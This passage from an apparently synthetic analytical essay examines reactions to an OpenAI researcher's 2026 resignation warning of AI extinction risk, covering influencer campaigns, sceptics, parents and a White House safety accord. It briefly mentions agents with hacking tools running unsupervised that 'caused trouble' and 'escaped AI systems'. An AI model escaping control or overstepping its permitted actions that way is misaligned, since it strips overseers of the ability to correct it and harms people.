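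These links matter because Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the companies if he already believed the argument before he joined OpenAI. In the popular version of the story, he was a programmer who became frightened when he saw what he was building. His fear may still be sincere, and Goertzel himself thinks it is. Hubinger's reply is also weaker evidence, because Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about extinction.

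Coordination also does not explain the size of the audience well. A publicist can get somebody onto television, but the AI safety movement had been paying for attention for years, and the most-watched of ControlAI's sponsored videos had fewer than two million views. If the movement had known how to get 173 million, it would probably have done so before September 2026. The allegations against Coxon concern interviews and old grants, not fake accounts or paid views.

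His opponents organised too. Johnston, whose watchdog organisation is critical of the AI industry, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted these into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been around for a long time, but posts using them jumped immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future.

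This shows who was loudest, but it is weaker evidence that anyone was giving instructions. Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted the attacks, so he was bound to find them active when the subject was in the news, and people with the same interests can say the same things without coordinating. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left. Stronger evidence, of payment, came in November from the same watchdog. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that companies or groups had likely paid over 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of being advertisements.

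### How sceptics and parents answered

Many sceptics complained that Coxon had given people nothing to check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and warned that fear without details would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had disclosed no wrongdoing the public did not already know about. Coxon accepted that he was revealing no secrets, as his subject was the race between the companies, which is public.

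The complaint is still a good one. People who believed Coxon learned that well-informed people were afraid but learned little about why, so the episode worked mainly as an elite cue. Axios' editors conceded that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Forlini also wanted evidence, but suggested that Coxon's vagueness might make it easier for other employees to speak up without having to prove a case.

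Conservative writers suspected a sales pitch or a political campaign. By 10 September, Stauffer (2026) had already pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations, and Sanders's announcement the week before shows that they did. But the timing doesn't show that the warnings were a stunt, because campaigners and people with something true to report both make announcements when the public is paying attention.

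Newport gave the most technical answer. He explained that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, then carries out the steps in the model's reply. Most agents are harmless coding assistants. The ones that caused trouble over the summer had hacking tools, models without their usual safeguards, few checks on their actions, and days to run without supervision. He thinks companies could stop building that kind immediately and lose almost no revenue, and that agents based on language models can't become superintelligent on their own.

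Newport's account of the accidents is convincing, and more useful to a regulator than Coxon's posts were. It gives less support to his view about superintelligence, because the loop he describes would look the same whether the model inside it was stupid or brilliant, so it can't show how capable such a model may become. In practice, he also ended up close to the believers. He called the companies' conduct reckless, welcomed a proposed boycott of their products and asked whether it was Congress's turn to act.

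Some parents took the warnings personally. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN that Molly Kinder stopped abruptly when she read the posts on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school. An arts reporter in Forlini's group chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Coxon had no real answer for her, because he was mainly urging other AI researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like.

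The comments under Newport's essay show more of how people felt, though his readers are hardly typical. One asked whether somebody could just unplug the AI. Another felt appalled and powerless, and wanted something like the parents' groups that formed over children and smartphones. A third expected no regulation until after a disaster. Several suspected that the companies were stoking fear to shut out competitors. Most commenters were angry or resigned, and few described changing anything in their own lives.

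### What was left by December

Interest in the posts faded quickly. Of the 173 million views they had by 25 September, 82% came in the first day and a half and only four million in the last twelve days. Discussion of the subject continued. Over the next ten weeks, the Senate held a hearing, critical articles about the rationalists appeared, and the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic. Sanders was still calling for a ban in December. In one survey, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction also rose after the summer, but the survey can't separate Coxon's effect from that of the escaped AI systems.

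Voters and investors mostly acted for reasons other than the claim that AI might kill everyone. In November people voted against data centres, and Anthropic sold its shares at a very high price ten weeks after its own staff had publicly made that claim.

The accord also outlasted the news coverage. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a bill requiring outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. The companies have now promised such audits to a president who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, though the accord is voluntary.
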